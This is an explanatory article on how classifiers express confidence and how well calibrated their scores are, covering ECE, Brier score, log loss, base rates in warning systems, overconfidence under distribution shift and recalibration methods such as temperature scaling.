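# How automated classifiers express uncertainty and flag dangerous cases in high-stakes decisions

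## What does a classifier's confidence score mean?

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each case to one of several categories. A hospital may use one to sort patients into those who have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and those who do not. A phone app may sort photographs of mushrooms into edible and poisonous species, and a self-driving car's software sorts shapes in a camera image into pedestrians, vehicles and background. Developers rarely write the sorting rules by hand. They collect cases whose true category is already known, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers fit those cases well.

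A classifier usually gives each category a score between 0 and 1, and its confidence is the score of the category it ranks first. The lower-ranked scores also matter when a mistake can do serious harm. For example, an answer of "edible" with a confidence of 0.84 doesn't justify eating something if the remaining 0.16 belongs to a deadly species. In this example, the deadly species is the dangerous class, the category whose members cause serious harm if they go unnoticed.

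Other parts of a system can act on the confidence scores. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give two examples in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. A car should rely more on its other sensors when braking if its network cannot confidently detect whether something blocks the road, and a diagnostic program should pass the patient to a doctor when its confidence is low. Both rules depend on a confidence of 0.8 having a definite meaning.

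### From raw outputs to scores

Many classifiers are neural networks, programs built from layers of simple arithmetic units. The last layer produces one number per category, called a logit, which can be negative or far above 1. The softmax function turns the logits into scores. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all of them:

score of category k = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

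If a mushroom photograph produces logits of 3 for "edible", 1 for "harmless but inedible" and 0 for "poisonous", their exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 23.80, gives scores of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. With only two categories, a single logit z is enough, and the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), converts it to a score p. A logit of 0 becomes 0.5, a logit of 2 becomes 0.88 and a logit of −3 becomes 0.05. Conversely, the logit is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)).

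Both functions produce scores that look like probabilities, because they lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, but neither ties those scores to how often anything happens. Doubling the three mushroom logits would leave the order of the categories and the final answer unchanged, but the scores would become 0.980, 0.018 and 0.002. The apparent risk of poison would fall from about 1 in 24 to about 1 in 400. Only a comparison with real mushrooms can show which set of scores is right, and Lane (2025) notes in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* that scores often fail such comparisons.

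### Calibration

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

where Y is the true category, Ŷ is the classifier's answer and P̂ is its confidence. The vertical bar means "given that". The probability of being right, given a stated confidence of p, must equal p. A classifier is overconfident where its confidence exceeds the share of right answers, and underconfident where it falls short of that share.

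For a question with two possible answers, such as septic or not septic, the same condition can apply directly to the score of the dangerous class. Among patients with a sepsis score of 0.2, about 20% should turn out to have sepsis.

In their survey *Classifier Calibration*, Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) distinguish three kinds of calibration for classifiers with more than two categories. Confidence calibration requires only the top score to match how often the classifier's answer is correct. Classwise calibration requires each category's score, taken separately, to match how often that category occurs. Multiclass calibration, the strictest, requires the whole list of scores to match. Among all cases scored 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, for example, the three categories must occur 10%, 20% and 70% of the time. Pavlovic (2025) illustrates why the choice matters in *Understanding Model Calibration*,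 using two classifiers that label the same image "no creature" with equal confidence but divide the remaining probability differently between "person" and "animal". A test of the top score alone would miss this difference, although a self-driving car might need to act differently on the two sets of scores.

Calibration is also a property of groups of cases, not of single cases. The UK Met Office used to explain on its website, in a passage quoted by Silva Filho and colleagues, that a dry day does not prove an 80% rain forecast wrong. Such forecasts are well calibrated if rain falls on about 80% of the days they cover. Hoessly (2025) points out in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* that a patient's true risk is unobservable. The doctor sees only whether the patient had the disease. Within a group, errors in opposite directions can cancel. If 100 patients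 all have a score of 0.2, but the real disease rate is 10% in the younger half and 30% in the older half, the classifier is calibrated for the whole group even though its score is wrong for both halves.

A reliability diagram is the usual way to show calibration. To draw one, an evaluator takes cases with known outcomes that weren't used in training and sorts them by score into bins (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on). The evaluator then plots a point for each bin, with the mean score on the horizontal axis and the share of cases in which the event occurred on the vertical axis. If the classifier is perfectly calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal. If the scores are the classifier's confidence in its top answer, points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence.

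The method is older than machine learning. Silva Filho and colleagues draw such a diagram from 123 rain forecasts published in 1920. Rain followed 7 of the 31 forecasts between 20% and 29%, or 23%, which is within the forecast range. It followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53%, so those forecasts were somewhat too low. With so few forecasts, small changes matter. If one more of those 15 days had been dry, the figure would have been 47%.

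### Expected calibration error, Brier score and log loss

The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average distance between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by the number of cases in it:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here n is the number of all cases, nₘ the number in bin m, accₘ the share of right answers in that bin and confₘ its mean confidence. Pavlovic works through nine pictures of cats, dogs and toads, with five bins of equal width. Two of the bins are empty, and the other three look like this:

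| Confidence | Cases | Mean confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.045 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 0.688 | 0.750 | 0.063 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 3 | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.200 |

The weighted average of the gaps, called the expected calibration error (ECE), is 0.104. With ten bins instead of five, the same nine answers would give 0.176, mainly because one wrong answer with a confidence of 0.92 would be alone in its bin. An ECE therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports the binning. Because it averages over all cases, it can also hide large errors on rare classes.

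Two other measures need no bins. The Brier score is the mean squared distance between the stated probability p of an event and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The log loss, also known as cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood, is the mean of the negative natural logarithm of the score that the classifier gave to the true category:

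log loss = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln(score of the true category of case i)

Four invented patients show how the two behave.

| Patient | Sepsis score | Outcome | Squared error | Negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | septic | 0.01 | 0.105 |
| B | 0.3 | septic | 0.49 | 1.204 |
| C | 0.2 | not septic | 0.04 | 0.223 |
| D | 0.1 | not septic | 0.01 | 0.105 |
| Mean | | | 0.138 | 0.409 |

Patient B, whom the classifier rated as unlikely to have sepsis, accounts for most of both totals. If B's score had been 0.01, the Brier score would have roughly doubled to 0.260 and the log loss would have tripled to 1.26. With a score of exactly 0, the log loss would be infinite, while the Brier score would rise only to 0.265.

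Both measures are proper scoring rules: penalties that are lowest on average when the forecaster states the true probability. For the Brier score a line of algebra proves it. If the event has a true probability q and the classifier states p, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right does not depend on the forecast, and the second is zero only when p equals q. Some sensible-looking penalties are not lowest when the forecast matches the true risk. If the penalty is the absolute difference between p and y, a forecaster facing a true risk of 10% would expect a penalty of 0.18 for stating 10% and only 0.10 for stating zero, so forecasters would do better by stating small risks as zero.

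The Brier score has a weakness when outcomes are dangerous, because it penalizes overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally. Hoessly discusses two wrong forecasts of a true risk of 10%. A forecast of 0% has an expected score of 0.1, and a forecast of 25% has a worse one, 0.1125, although most people would rather be told 25% than be told there is no risk. Log loss scores the 25% forecast as better, because a forecast of 0% receives an infinite penalty if the event occurs.

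One also cannot compare Brier scores from different populations. Hoessly simulated forecasts of osteoporosis and smoking based on a health survey in which 7% of people had osteoporosis and 26% smoked. Osteoporosis forecasts that were deliberately 10 percentage points too high had a median score of 0.064, while perfect smoking forecasts had a median of 0.168. The wrong forecasts got the better (lower) score because osteoporosis is rarer and most people's outcomes were easier to predict.

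### Calibration and discrimination

A classifier can be calibrated and still be useless. Suppose 1% of cases are dangerous and it gives every case a score of 0.01. Of the cases with that score, 1% are dangerous, so calibration is perfect and the ECE is 0, but the scores can't distinguish the dangerous cases from the rest. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, use a classifier like this, which always outputs the base rates (the overall share of each category), to show that calibration alone doesn't measure usefulness.

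A constant classifier, which gives every case the same score, lacks discrimination, the ability to score dangerous cases higher than harmless ones. The common measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of dangerous cases caught against the share of harmless cases wrongly flagged, for every possible cut-off. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half. It is 0.5 for the constant classifier and 1 for a perfect ranking.

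A classifier can rank cases perfectly and still give badly wrong probabilities. A second classifier might give every dangerous case 0.03 and every harmless case 0.02. Its AUC is 1, but all the cases it gives a 3% risk are dangerous. A milder version of this problem occurs in practice. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) examine ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. Its AUC was 0.91, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied. They note that dividing all of its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, even though women at extreme risk would then seem safe.

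Proper scoring rules penalize both failings. Silva Filho and colleagues explain that the average penalty splits into a calibration loss, which comes from scores that do not match frequencies, and a refinement loss, which comes from giving the same score to cases in different categories. Of the two invented classifiers, the constant one has a Brier score of 0.0099, all of it refinement loss, and the perfect ranker has a score of 0.0098, all of it calibration loss. The totals are nearly equal, but only the second classifier is easy to repair, by replacing 0.03 with 1 and 0.02 with 0.

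Specialists disagree about what this means for evaluation. Ferrer and Ramos argue that proper scoring rules should judge a finished system and that calibration measures are only diagnostic tools for its developers. Van Calster and colleagues consider a calibration plot essential in every study of a medical model. The 1% example gives some support to each view. If the rule is to act on any stated risk of 10% or more, neither classifier ever triggers action, and their almost identical Brier scores fairly reflect that. But a hospital that can correct the scores needs to know which classifier it has, and it can't learn that from the total Brier score.

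### What a warning means when danger is rare

A warning system adds a threshold and warns when the score is at or above it. Where to set the threshold depends on how bad it is to miss a dangerous case compared with warning about a harmless one. There are four possible outcomes, because a case can be dangerous or harmless and can get a warning or not. For example, a system might screen 10,000 cases, 1% of them dangerous, with a sensitivity of 90% (the share of dangerous cases that get a warning) and a specificity of 95% (the share of harmless cases that get none).

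| | Dangerous | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No warning | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| All | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The miss rate is the share of dangerous cases that get no warning, 10 of 100 or 10%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that get a warning, 495 of 9,900 or 5%. The positive predictive value is the share of warnings that concern a dangerous case, 90 of 585 or about 15%. Most warnings are false because harmless cases outnumber dangerous ones 99 to 1, so even a 5% false alarm rate produces far more false warnings than correct ones. A case without a warning has only about a 1 in 940 chance of being dangerous.

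People easily confuse these rates because each divides by a different total. The miss rate is a share of the truly dangerous cases and the false alarm rate is a share of the safe ones, but nobody knows which kind a case is when the warning appears. Van Calster and colleagues therefore consider the positive predictive value, the share of warnings that turn out to be correct, more relevant in the clinic.

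The share of warnings that are right also depends heavily on the base rate. In the ADNEX data, 49% of the tumours were malignant. At a threshold of 10%, the model flagged 414 malignant and 164 benign tumours and missed 20 malignant ones. Its false alarm rate was 36%, about seven times that of the system in the table, but 72% of its warnings were right. If the same sensitivity and specificity held in a population where 1% of tumours were malignant, fewer than 3% of its warnings would be right.

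If the scores in the 10,000-case example are calibrated, the 585 flagged cases must have a mean score of about 0.15, the share of them that are dangerous. A typical warning from such a system therefore concerns a case that is probably harmless, and readers could see this if the calibrated score were printed beside the warning.

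## Why are the scores of trained classifiers often wrong?

Most neural networks learn by minimising the log loss. This is a proper scoring rule, which means that its average is lowest when every score equals the true probability. Training still often fails to produce calibrated scores, because it lowers the average loss over the training cases, not over new ones. The label of a training photograph gives 1 to the true category and 0 to all the others. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, points out that such labels push scores towards 1 without allowing for wrong answers.

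The log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily, which discourages high confidence while a network still gets many training cases wrong. Large networks eventually classify nearly all their training cases correctly. After that, as Guo and colleagues explain, training can reduce the loss further only by raising confidence, and it can do this simply by making the logits larger. If the mushroom photograph with logits of 3, 1 and 0 is a training case labelled "edible", doubling the logits cuts its log loss from 0.17 to 0.02. But if a new mushroom with the same logits is poisonous, doubling them raises its log loss from 3.17 to 6.02.

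A hypothetical network chooses between two categories with the same confidence every time, and it is right on all its training cases but only 80% of new ones. Its average confidence is the same on both sets, even though its accuracy is lower on the new cases.

| Confidence | Log loss, training cases | Log loss, new cases | ECE, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.640 | 0.150 |
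| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.929 | 0.190 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 1.382 | 0.199 |

The training loss falls with every row while the probabilities for new cases get worse. Accuracy on new cases stays at 80%, so a developer who watches only accuracy won't notice the decline.

### Overconfidence in deep networks

In 2017 Guo and colleagues showed that the leading image networks of the time were poorly calibrated. This surprised them because Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana had found in 2005 that neural networks, then much smaller, typically gave calibrated probabilities on two-category tasks. One comparison used CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 categories. LeNet, a five-layer network from 1998, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.049. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its ECE was 0.165 and its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

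Researchers looked for causes by varying one design feature at a time. Adding layers, or adding pattern detectors to each layer, could lower the error rate but substantially raised the expected calibration error (ECE). Batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing between layers to make training easier, left a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. Weight decay, a penalty on large internal weights, improved calibration, and increasing the penalty kept improving it well past the amount that gave the best accuracy. At the time of the study, however, developers were using little or no weight decay.

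Most of these results fit the mechanism. A bigger network can more easily get all its training cases right, and weight decay discourages large logits. The experiments don't prove that this mechanism is the cause, and Guo and colleagues say they cannot claim causality. They offer no firm explanation for the effect of batch normalisation.

Their most direct evidence comes from a single training run of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. After 250 passes through the training data, they cut the learning rate, the size of each adjustment, to a tenth. On test images, the error rate and the log loss, which scores the predicted probabilities, both dropped immediately. For the rest of the run, the log loss got worse while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%. A developer who keeps the version with the fewest errors therefore keeps one with worse probabilities than an earlier version. *Too Sharp, Too Sure*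 (2026) likewise describes it as a common observation that calibration on training and test data can drift apart even while accuracy improves.

A low ECE on an easy task is weak evidence that the same training method will give good probabilities on a hard one. If a classifier is right 98% of the time, its average confidence can be at most two percentage points too high. In the 2017 study, the ECE was below 0.01 on photographs of house numbers and on a set of news articles, but the networks were wrong on only 2% and 3% of those cases.

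Overconfidence remains a problem for networks trained from scratch on small data sets. In *Calibration in One Go*, Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026) trained a 101-layer ResNet from scratch on CIFAR-100. It classified 65% of the test images correctly, with a log loss of 2.98. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant fitted on held-out cases, cut the loss to 1.78 without changing any answers. Much of the original loss therefore came from exaggerated confidence.

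### Older methods on tabular data

Many medical and financial classifiers work on tables of measurements rather than images, often with methods older than deep learning. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) lists support vector machines and boosted trees among the methods with documented miscalibration. These methods can produce wrong scores even without overfitting, because the errors come from how the scores are computed.

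Naive Bayes starts with the odds given by the base rate and multiplies them by a factor for each observation, as if the observations were independent. Suppose 10% of patients have sepsis, and that fever and a fast pulse are each four times as common among septic patients as among the rest. For a patient with both, naive Bayes multiplies the odds of 1 to 9 by 16 and gives a score of 0.64. If the pulse is fast only because of the fever, it adds no information, and the correct probability is 0.31. Likewise, related observations that count against sepsis lower the score too far. Naive Bayes scores, which Lane calls "ostensible probabilities", therefore tend to be too close to 0 and 1.

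A support vector machine finds the boundary that separates two categories with the widest possible gap, and it outputs a case's signed distance from that boundary. Its training penalty is zero for every case far enough on the correct side, so training does not make the distances reflect how often cases at a given distance belong to each category. Rescaling the distances to between 0 and 1 does not alone make them accurate probabilities.

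Boosted trees add up many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Some programs treat the weighted share of trees that vote for a category as its probability. These scores tend to bunch in the middle, because the later trees are trained mainly on difficult cases and rarely all agree even about an easy one. Versions that minimise the log loss directly can instead become overconfident after too many trees, for the same reason as a large network. Aavola (2025) notes in *In-Depth Analysis of Miscalibration In Binary Classification* that the same model may overestimate at some scores and underestimate at others.

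Newer methods for tables are better calibrated on average. TabPFN is a neural network that its developers trained in advance on many other tables, so it can classify a new one without training from scratch. *TabTune* (2025) reports an ECE below 0.05 for TabPFN and often above 0.08 for ensemble baselines, which include boosted trees. *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026) applies the same kinds of method to numerical summaries of images and other data. Tree methods again rank poorly there, and the curve for a linear support vector machine lies far from the diagonal of the reliability diagram. However, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TabReliBench*, found that networks like TabPFN are often poorly calibrated on the tasks that are hardest to classify.

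### Newer image models

The trend that Guo and colleagues described did not continue for image networks. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 models from 16 families on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Several of the newest families were more accurate and better calibrated than older ones. The Vision Transformer and the MLP-Mixer were among the best. Neither uses convolutions, the small pattern detectors that older image networks slide across a picture.

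Within most families, the larger models still had a slightly higher ECE, but their error rate was much lower. A large Vision Transformer, for instance, had an error rate of 11.8% and an ECE of 0.017, compared with 19.4% and 0.010 for a smaller one. Minderer and colleagues also compared the models' total penalties when people could reject doubtful answers for a fixed penalty. In most settings, the more accurate model had the lower total despite its higher ECE.

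More training data did not explain the improvement. Developers often pretrain an image model on a large general collection of images and then fine-tune it on the task of interest. Minderer and colleagues pretrained one ResNet design on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, the three versions had ECEs of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. By elimination, the researchers suspected that the architecture (the arrangement of the network's layers) was responsible, but they did not test this directly.

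Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found a different error, underconfidence, in later models. They compared three networks that they class as current, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA (published in 2022 and 2023), with a ResNet, a Vision Transformer and a Swin Transformer. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, ConvNeXt was more accurate than the Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a much higher ECE (0.094 against 0.038). If all of ConvNeXt's calibration error is underconfidence, its average confidence was only about 77%.

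The two studies agree that the Vision Transformer is fairly well calibrated but disagree about whether accuracy and calibration improve together. The choice of models is a likelier explanation for this conflict than the method of measurement, since ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA are all newer than the 2021 study. Minderer and colleagues found that changing the number of bins could reverse the relation between accuracy and ECE within one model family, but Hekler and colleagues saw the same pattern when they repeated their analysis with 25 and 50 bins instead of 15.

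Hekler and colleagues did not isolate the cause of the underconfidence. Label smoothing, a training technique that replaces the labels 1 and 0 with less extreme numbers, is one possible cause. If the smoothing strength is λ and there are C categories, the true category gets a label of 1 − λ + λ/C. With two categories and a strength of 0.05, that label is 0.975, so training loss is lowest at a confidence of 0.975 even for a network that is always right. In the 2021 study, the only family that showed strong underconfidence was also the only one whose developers had used label smoothing.

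Hekler and colleagues suggest that underconfidence may be an advantage in medicine, where caution is often preferable. That depends on which category the classifier predicts. If a two-category classifier predicts "benign" with too little confidence, it overstates the risk of cancer and may cause unnecessary tests, but if it predicts "malignant" with too little confidence, it understates that risk.

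### When low loss implies calibration

The same training objective has thus produced both calibrated and overconfident networks, and a modified form of it has produced underconfident ones. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a mathematical condition that separates calibrated classifiers from the rest. The condition applies to questions with two possible answers and is based on how much adjusting only a classifier's final scores could lower its loss.

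If a classifier gives many patients a sepsis score of 0.3 and only 20% of them have sepsis, replacing 0.3 with 0.2 lowers their mean Brier score by 0.1², or 0.01. Replacing a score with its observed frequency lowers the loss whenever the two differ, so a classifier is perfectly calibrated if no such replacement can lower its loss. Its loss may still be far from the lowest possible, because even a constant classifier, which gives every case the base rate, is perfectly calibrated.

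Real networks can't make arbitrary replacements, so the main theorem allows only gentle ones. An adjustment changes a score v to v + η(v), where η may not change faster than v itself. The post-processing gap is the largest reduction in the mean Brier score that such an adjustment can achieve. To measure calibration, they use the smooth calibration error:

smCE = maximum over η of the mean of (y − v) × η(v)

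Here y is the outcome, as in the Brier score, and η takes values between −1 and 1 under the same limit on its rate of change. The measure is zero exactly when the classifier is perfectly calibrated, and unlike the ECE it needs no bins. The theorem links the two quantities in both directions:

smCE² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × smCE

For example, if no gentle adjustment to the classifier's scores can lower the Brier score by more than 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. A similar result holds for the log loss, with adjustments to the logits instead.

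This may explain why some deep networks are calibrated without any repair. A gentle adjustment maps one number to another, and a few extra layers could compute it. If such an adjustment would noticeably lower the loss, further training or a slightly deeper network should achieve the same improvement. A network that can't be noticeably improved in these ways should therefore be nearly calibrated, even if its answers are far from perfect. Błasiok and colleagues prove the theorem, but they call its link to real networks heuristic and do not prove that ordinary training always reaches the required state.

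The condition can fail because the classifier is too simple. Logistic regression, a standard method in medicine, passes a weighted sum of the measurements through the sigmoid function. Błasiok and colleagues construct an example with a single measurement x and equal numbers of positive and negative cases. Negative cases are spread evenly from −3 to 1 and positive ones from −1 to 3, so the true probability of a positive case is 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. The sigmoid curve with the lowest log loss is close to 1 / (1 + exp(−1.45x)). It gives a case at x = 0.9 a score of about 0.79, although only half of such cases are positive. Pulling the middle scores towards 0.5 would lower the loss, but logistic regression cannot make that adjustment. More data would not help. Lane cites a proof by Bai and colleagues that logistic regression can be overconfident even with a large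 data set and few parameters.

For large networks, the difference between training loss and test loss matters more. The theorem guarantees calibration on new cases only if no adjustment can lower the loss on those cases. The networks of 2017 fitted small data sets almost perfectly, so a low training loss was weak evidence of a low test loss. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) connects this problem to when developers stop training. Developers of image classifiers watch the error rate and often keep training while the test loss rises, whereas developers of language models usually stop before it does.

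Błasiok and colleagues suggest that newer networks are calibrated because they learn from so much data that their training and test losses are nearly equal. ResNet experiments by Minderer and colleagues give this explanation little support, since pretraining on over 200 times as many images barely changed the expected calibration error (ECE). The experiments don't refute it, though, because every model was then fine-tuned on the same ImageNet training images.

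The condition also fails if training minimises something other than the plain loss, as with label smoothing. Whatever made ConvNeXt underconfident, a simple adjustment called temperature scaling reduced its ECE from 0.094 to 0.016. It reduced the ECE of the better-calibrated Vision Transformer less, from 0.038 to 0.021.

### Cases unlike the training data

A classifier whose confidence matches its accuracy on one population of cases may not do as well on another. A hospital may buy a new scanner or start treating older patients, and a self-driving car may drive into fog. A distribution shift is a difference like these between the cases a classifier was built and tested on and the cases it is used on. Under a shift, accuracy usually falls more than confidence does, so classifiers tend to become more overconfident.

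The scores are often wrong partly because many networks use units whose output is zero below a threshold and rises linearly above it. As an input moves away from the training data in a fixed direction, each logit eventually changes in proportion to the distance. The differences between logits then usually grow without limit, and softmax turns them into a confidence close to 1. Lane cites Munir and colleagues, who regard these units as a core reason for overconfidence far from the training data.

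A classifier can be right fairly often and still have a worse log loss than uniform guessing. Kalampalikis and colleagues report that their ResNet classified 46% of corrupted CIFAR-100 images correctly, but its log loss was 5.70, compared with 4.61 for assigning 1% to each of the 100 categories. Temperature scaling reduced the network's loss to 3.32. On rotated photographs of house numbers, the network classified 47% of the digits correctly, but its loss after scaling was still 3.05, compared with 2.30 for assigning 10% to each of the ten digits.

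Large modern image models lose less calibration when images are damaged. Minderer and colleagues tested several families of models on ImageNet photographs with added blur, pixelation and other damage. Calibration generally worsened as the damage increased, but more slowly for the Vision Transformer and the MLP-Mixer than for other families, and more slowly for large models than for small ones.

Hekler and colleagues tested older and current models on 97 shifted versions of ImageNet. Ninety-five combine 19 kinds of image damage with five levels of severity. The other two are 10,000 newly collected photographs (ImageNet-V2) and 7,500 natural photographs that an older ResNet misclassifies (ImageNet-A). As expected, the older models' expected calibration error (ECE) rose with the severity of the damage, but the current models' ECE fell even though they made more mistakes. On ImageNet-V2, ECE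 fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the current models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones.

ECE falls partly because two errors cancel. The current models start out underconfident, and the shift pushes them towards overconfidence. Minderer and colleagues had already seen this in their one strongly underconfident family, and warned that such models are better calibrated only for a particular amount of shift, not in general.

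The cancellation also explains why recalibration can do harm. Suppose a network classifies 86% of familiar photographs correctly with an average confidence of 77%, and 65% of blurred ones correctly with an average confidence of 66%. Recalibration on familiar photographs correctly raises the average confidence on them to 86%. If it also raises the average confidence on blurred photographs to 76%, the network becomes 11 points overconfident on them, up from 1 point.

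Hekler and colleagues observed this effect in EVA. At the two highest levels of damage, every recalibration method they tried left EVA with a higher ECE than no recalibration. Temperature scaling raised it by 0.018 at the fourth level and 0.034 at the fifth. Recalibration worsened EVA's calibration even on ImageNet-V2, where the shift is moderate. It improved ConvNeXt's calibration there but worsened it on ImageNet-A. The ResNet and the Vision Transformer, which were not underconfident to begin with, improved on both sets, and the Swin Transformer changed little under any method. Under severe shift, the current models still had a lower ECE after recalibration than the older ones.

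Results from web photographs did not carry over well to medicine. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned four of the networks on 780 breast ultrasound images, 10,015 photographs of skin lesions, 5,586 chest X-rays of children and 109,309 retinal scans. On all four data sets, the two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the Vision Transformer and BEiT, the opposite of what the 2021 ImageNet results suggest. Recalibration worked about as well on the skin images as on web photographs but less well on the other three sets. The simplest recalibration methods were the most reliable.

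The apparent resistance to shift also disappeared when Hekler and colleagues damaged the skin images in 15 different ways. The calibration error of all four networks rose along with their error rate, as in older studies. They conclude that the resistance on ImageNet came from extensive pretraining on similar pictures rather than from the design of the networks. A model's ImageNet results therefore can't tell a hospital how the model will behave on the hospital's own scans.

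Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, studied shifts that arise in practice, such as a change of mammography scanner, tissue stain or patient population. They trained 420 models on eight tasks. Models fine-tuned from foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad data, were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted images. Methods that improved calibration under shift often worsened it on familiar images, so a developer who doesn't know how far future cases will differ from past ones can't tune the scores to suit both kinds of image.

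## How can wrong scores be turned into usable probabilities?

A hospital that buys a sepsis classifier usually can't retrain it, but it can correct the scores by comparing them with its own patients' outcomes, which is called recalibration. The hospital runs the unchanged classifier on cases with known outcomes that weren't used in training, then fits a simple function that turns each score into a probability close to the observed frequency of sepsis. It applies this function to every new score. To check that the correction works, the hospital tests it on separate cases that were used for neither training nor fitting.

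Recalibration has to be fitted on new cases because an overfitted classifier can look calibrated on its training cases. It corrects scores only for cases like the held-out ones, and Hekler and colleagues found that it can do harm when later images differ. It also can't improve discrimination. Two patients with the same score still get the same probability, even if only one of them is septic. Berta and colleagues point out that recalibration can't reduce the refinement loss and can increase it.

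### Four ways to fit the correction

Platt scaling, which John Platt devised in 1999 for support vector machines, passes the logit z through a sigmoid with two adjustable numbers:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × z + b)))

A fitting program finds the a and b that give the lowest log loss on the held-out cases. A value of a between 0 and 1 shrinks the differences between scores, and b moves all the scores up or down. With a = 0.5 and b = −1, a score of 0.88 (logit 2) becomes 0.50, and a score of 0.05 (logit −3) becomes 0.08.

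The weakness of Platt scaling is its fixed shape. Silva Filho and colleagues show that it fails to repair overconfidence if its input is a score between 0 and 1 instead of a logit, because the S-shaped curve can't push such scores towards the middle. Beta calibration avoids this by using the logarithms of the score s and of 1 − s, each with its own multiplier:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × ln s − b × ln(1 − s) + c)))

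Near zero, a does most of the work, so the curve can bend differently for small risks than for large ones.

Histogram binning assumes no particular shape for the relationship between scores and probabilities. It divides the scores into bins and replaces each score with the share of dangerous cases in its bin. If 30 of 200 held-out patients with scores between 0.2 and 0.3 had sepsis, every later patient in that range gets a probability of 0.15. The method discards the difference between scores of 0.21 and 0.29. A higher bin can also get a lower probability than the one below it by chance.

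Isotonic regression chooses the bins from the data and keeps the probability from falling as the score rises. It sorts the outcomes by score and averages neighbours wherever a higher value comes before a lower one. Suppose eight patients, from the lowest score to the highest, have the outcomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. The third value is higher than the two after it, so the method averages all three, which gives 0, 0, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 1, 1, 1. No non-decreasing sequence has a lower Brier score on these eight patients.

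This freedom makes isotonic regression prone to overfitting. *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (2012) compares it with Platt scaling on boosted trees, using between 32 and 8,192 held-out cases. Platt scaling had lower squared error with fewer than about 2,000 cases.

Temperature scaling has only one adjustable number, the temperature T, and works with any number of categories. It divides every logit by T before the softmax:

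score of category k = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

If there are only two categories and their logits differ by 3, the confidence in the higher-scoring one before temperature scaling is 1 / (1 + exp(−3)), or 95%. A temperature of 2 halves the difference to 1.5 and lowers the confidence to 82%. For the mushroom photograph with logits of 3, 1 and 0, the same temperature lowers the score for "edible" from 0.844 to 0.629 and raises the score for "poisonous" from 0.042 to 0.140.

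The category that ranks first never changes, because dividing the logits by the same positive number, exponentiating them and dividing the results by their sum all preserve the order.

### How well the methods work

Guo and colleagues compared the methods on networks for images and text. They also tried matrix scaling, which replaces each logit with a weighted sum of all the logits plus a constant. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for four of their tests.

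| Test | Uncorrected | Histogram binning | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 100 categories (ResNet) | 0.165 | 0.027 | 0.050 | 0.013 | 0.255 |
| Photographs, 1,000 categories (DenseNet) | 0.063 | 0.045 | 0.052 | 0.020 | no solution |
| News articles, 20 topics | 0.080 | 0.036 | 0.055 | 0.041 | 0.091 |
| Film reviews, 2 categories | 0.066 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

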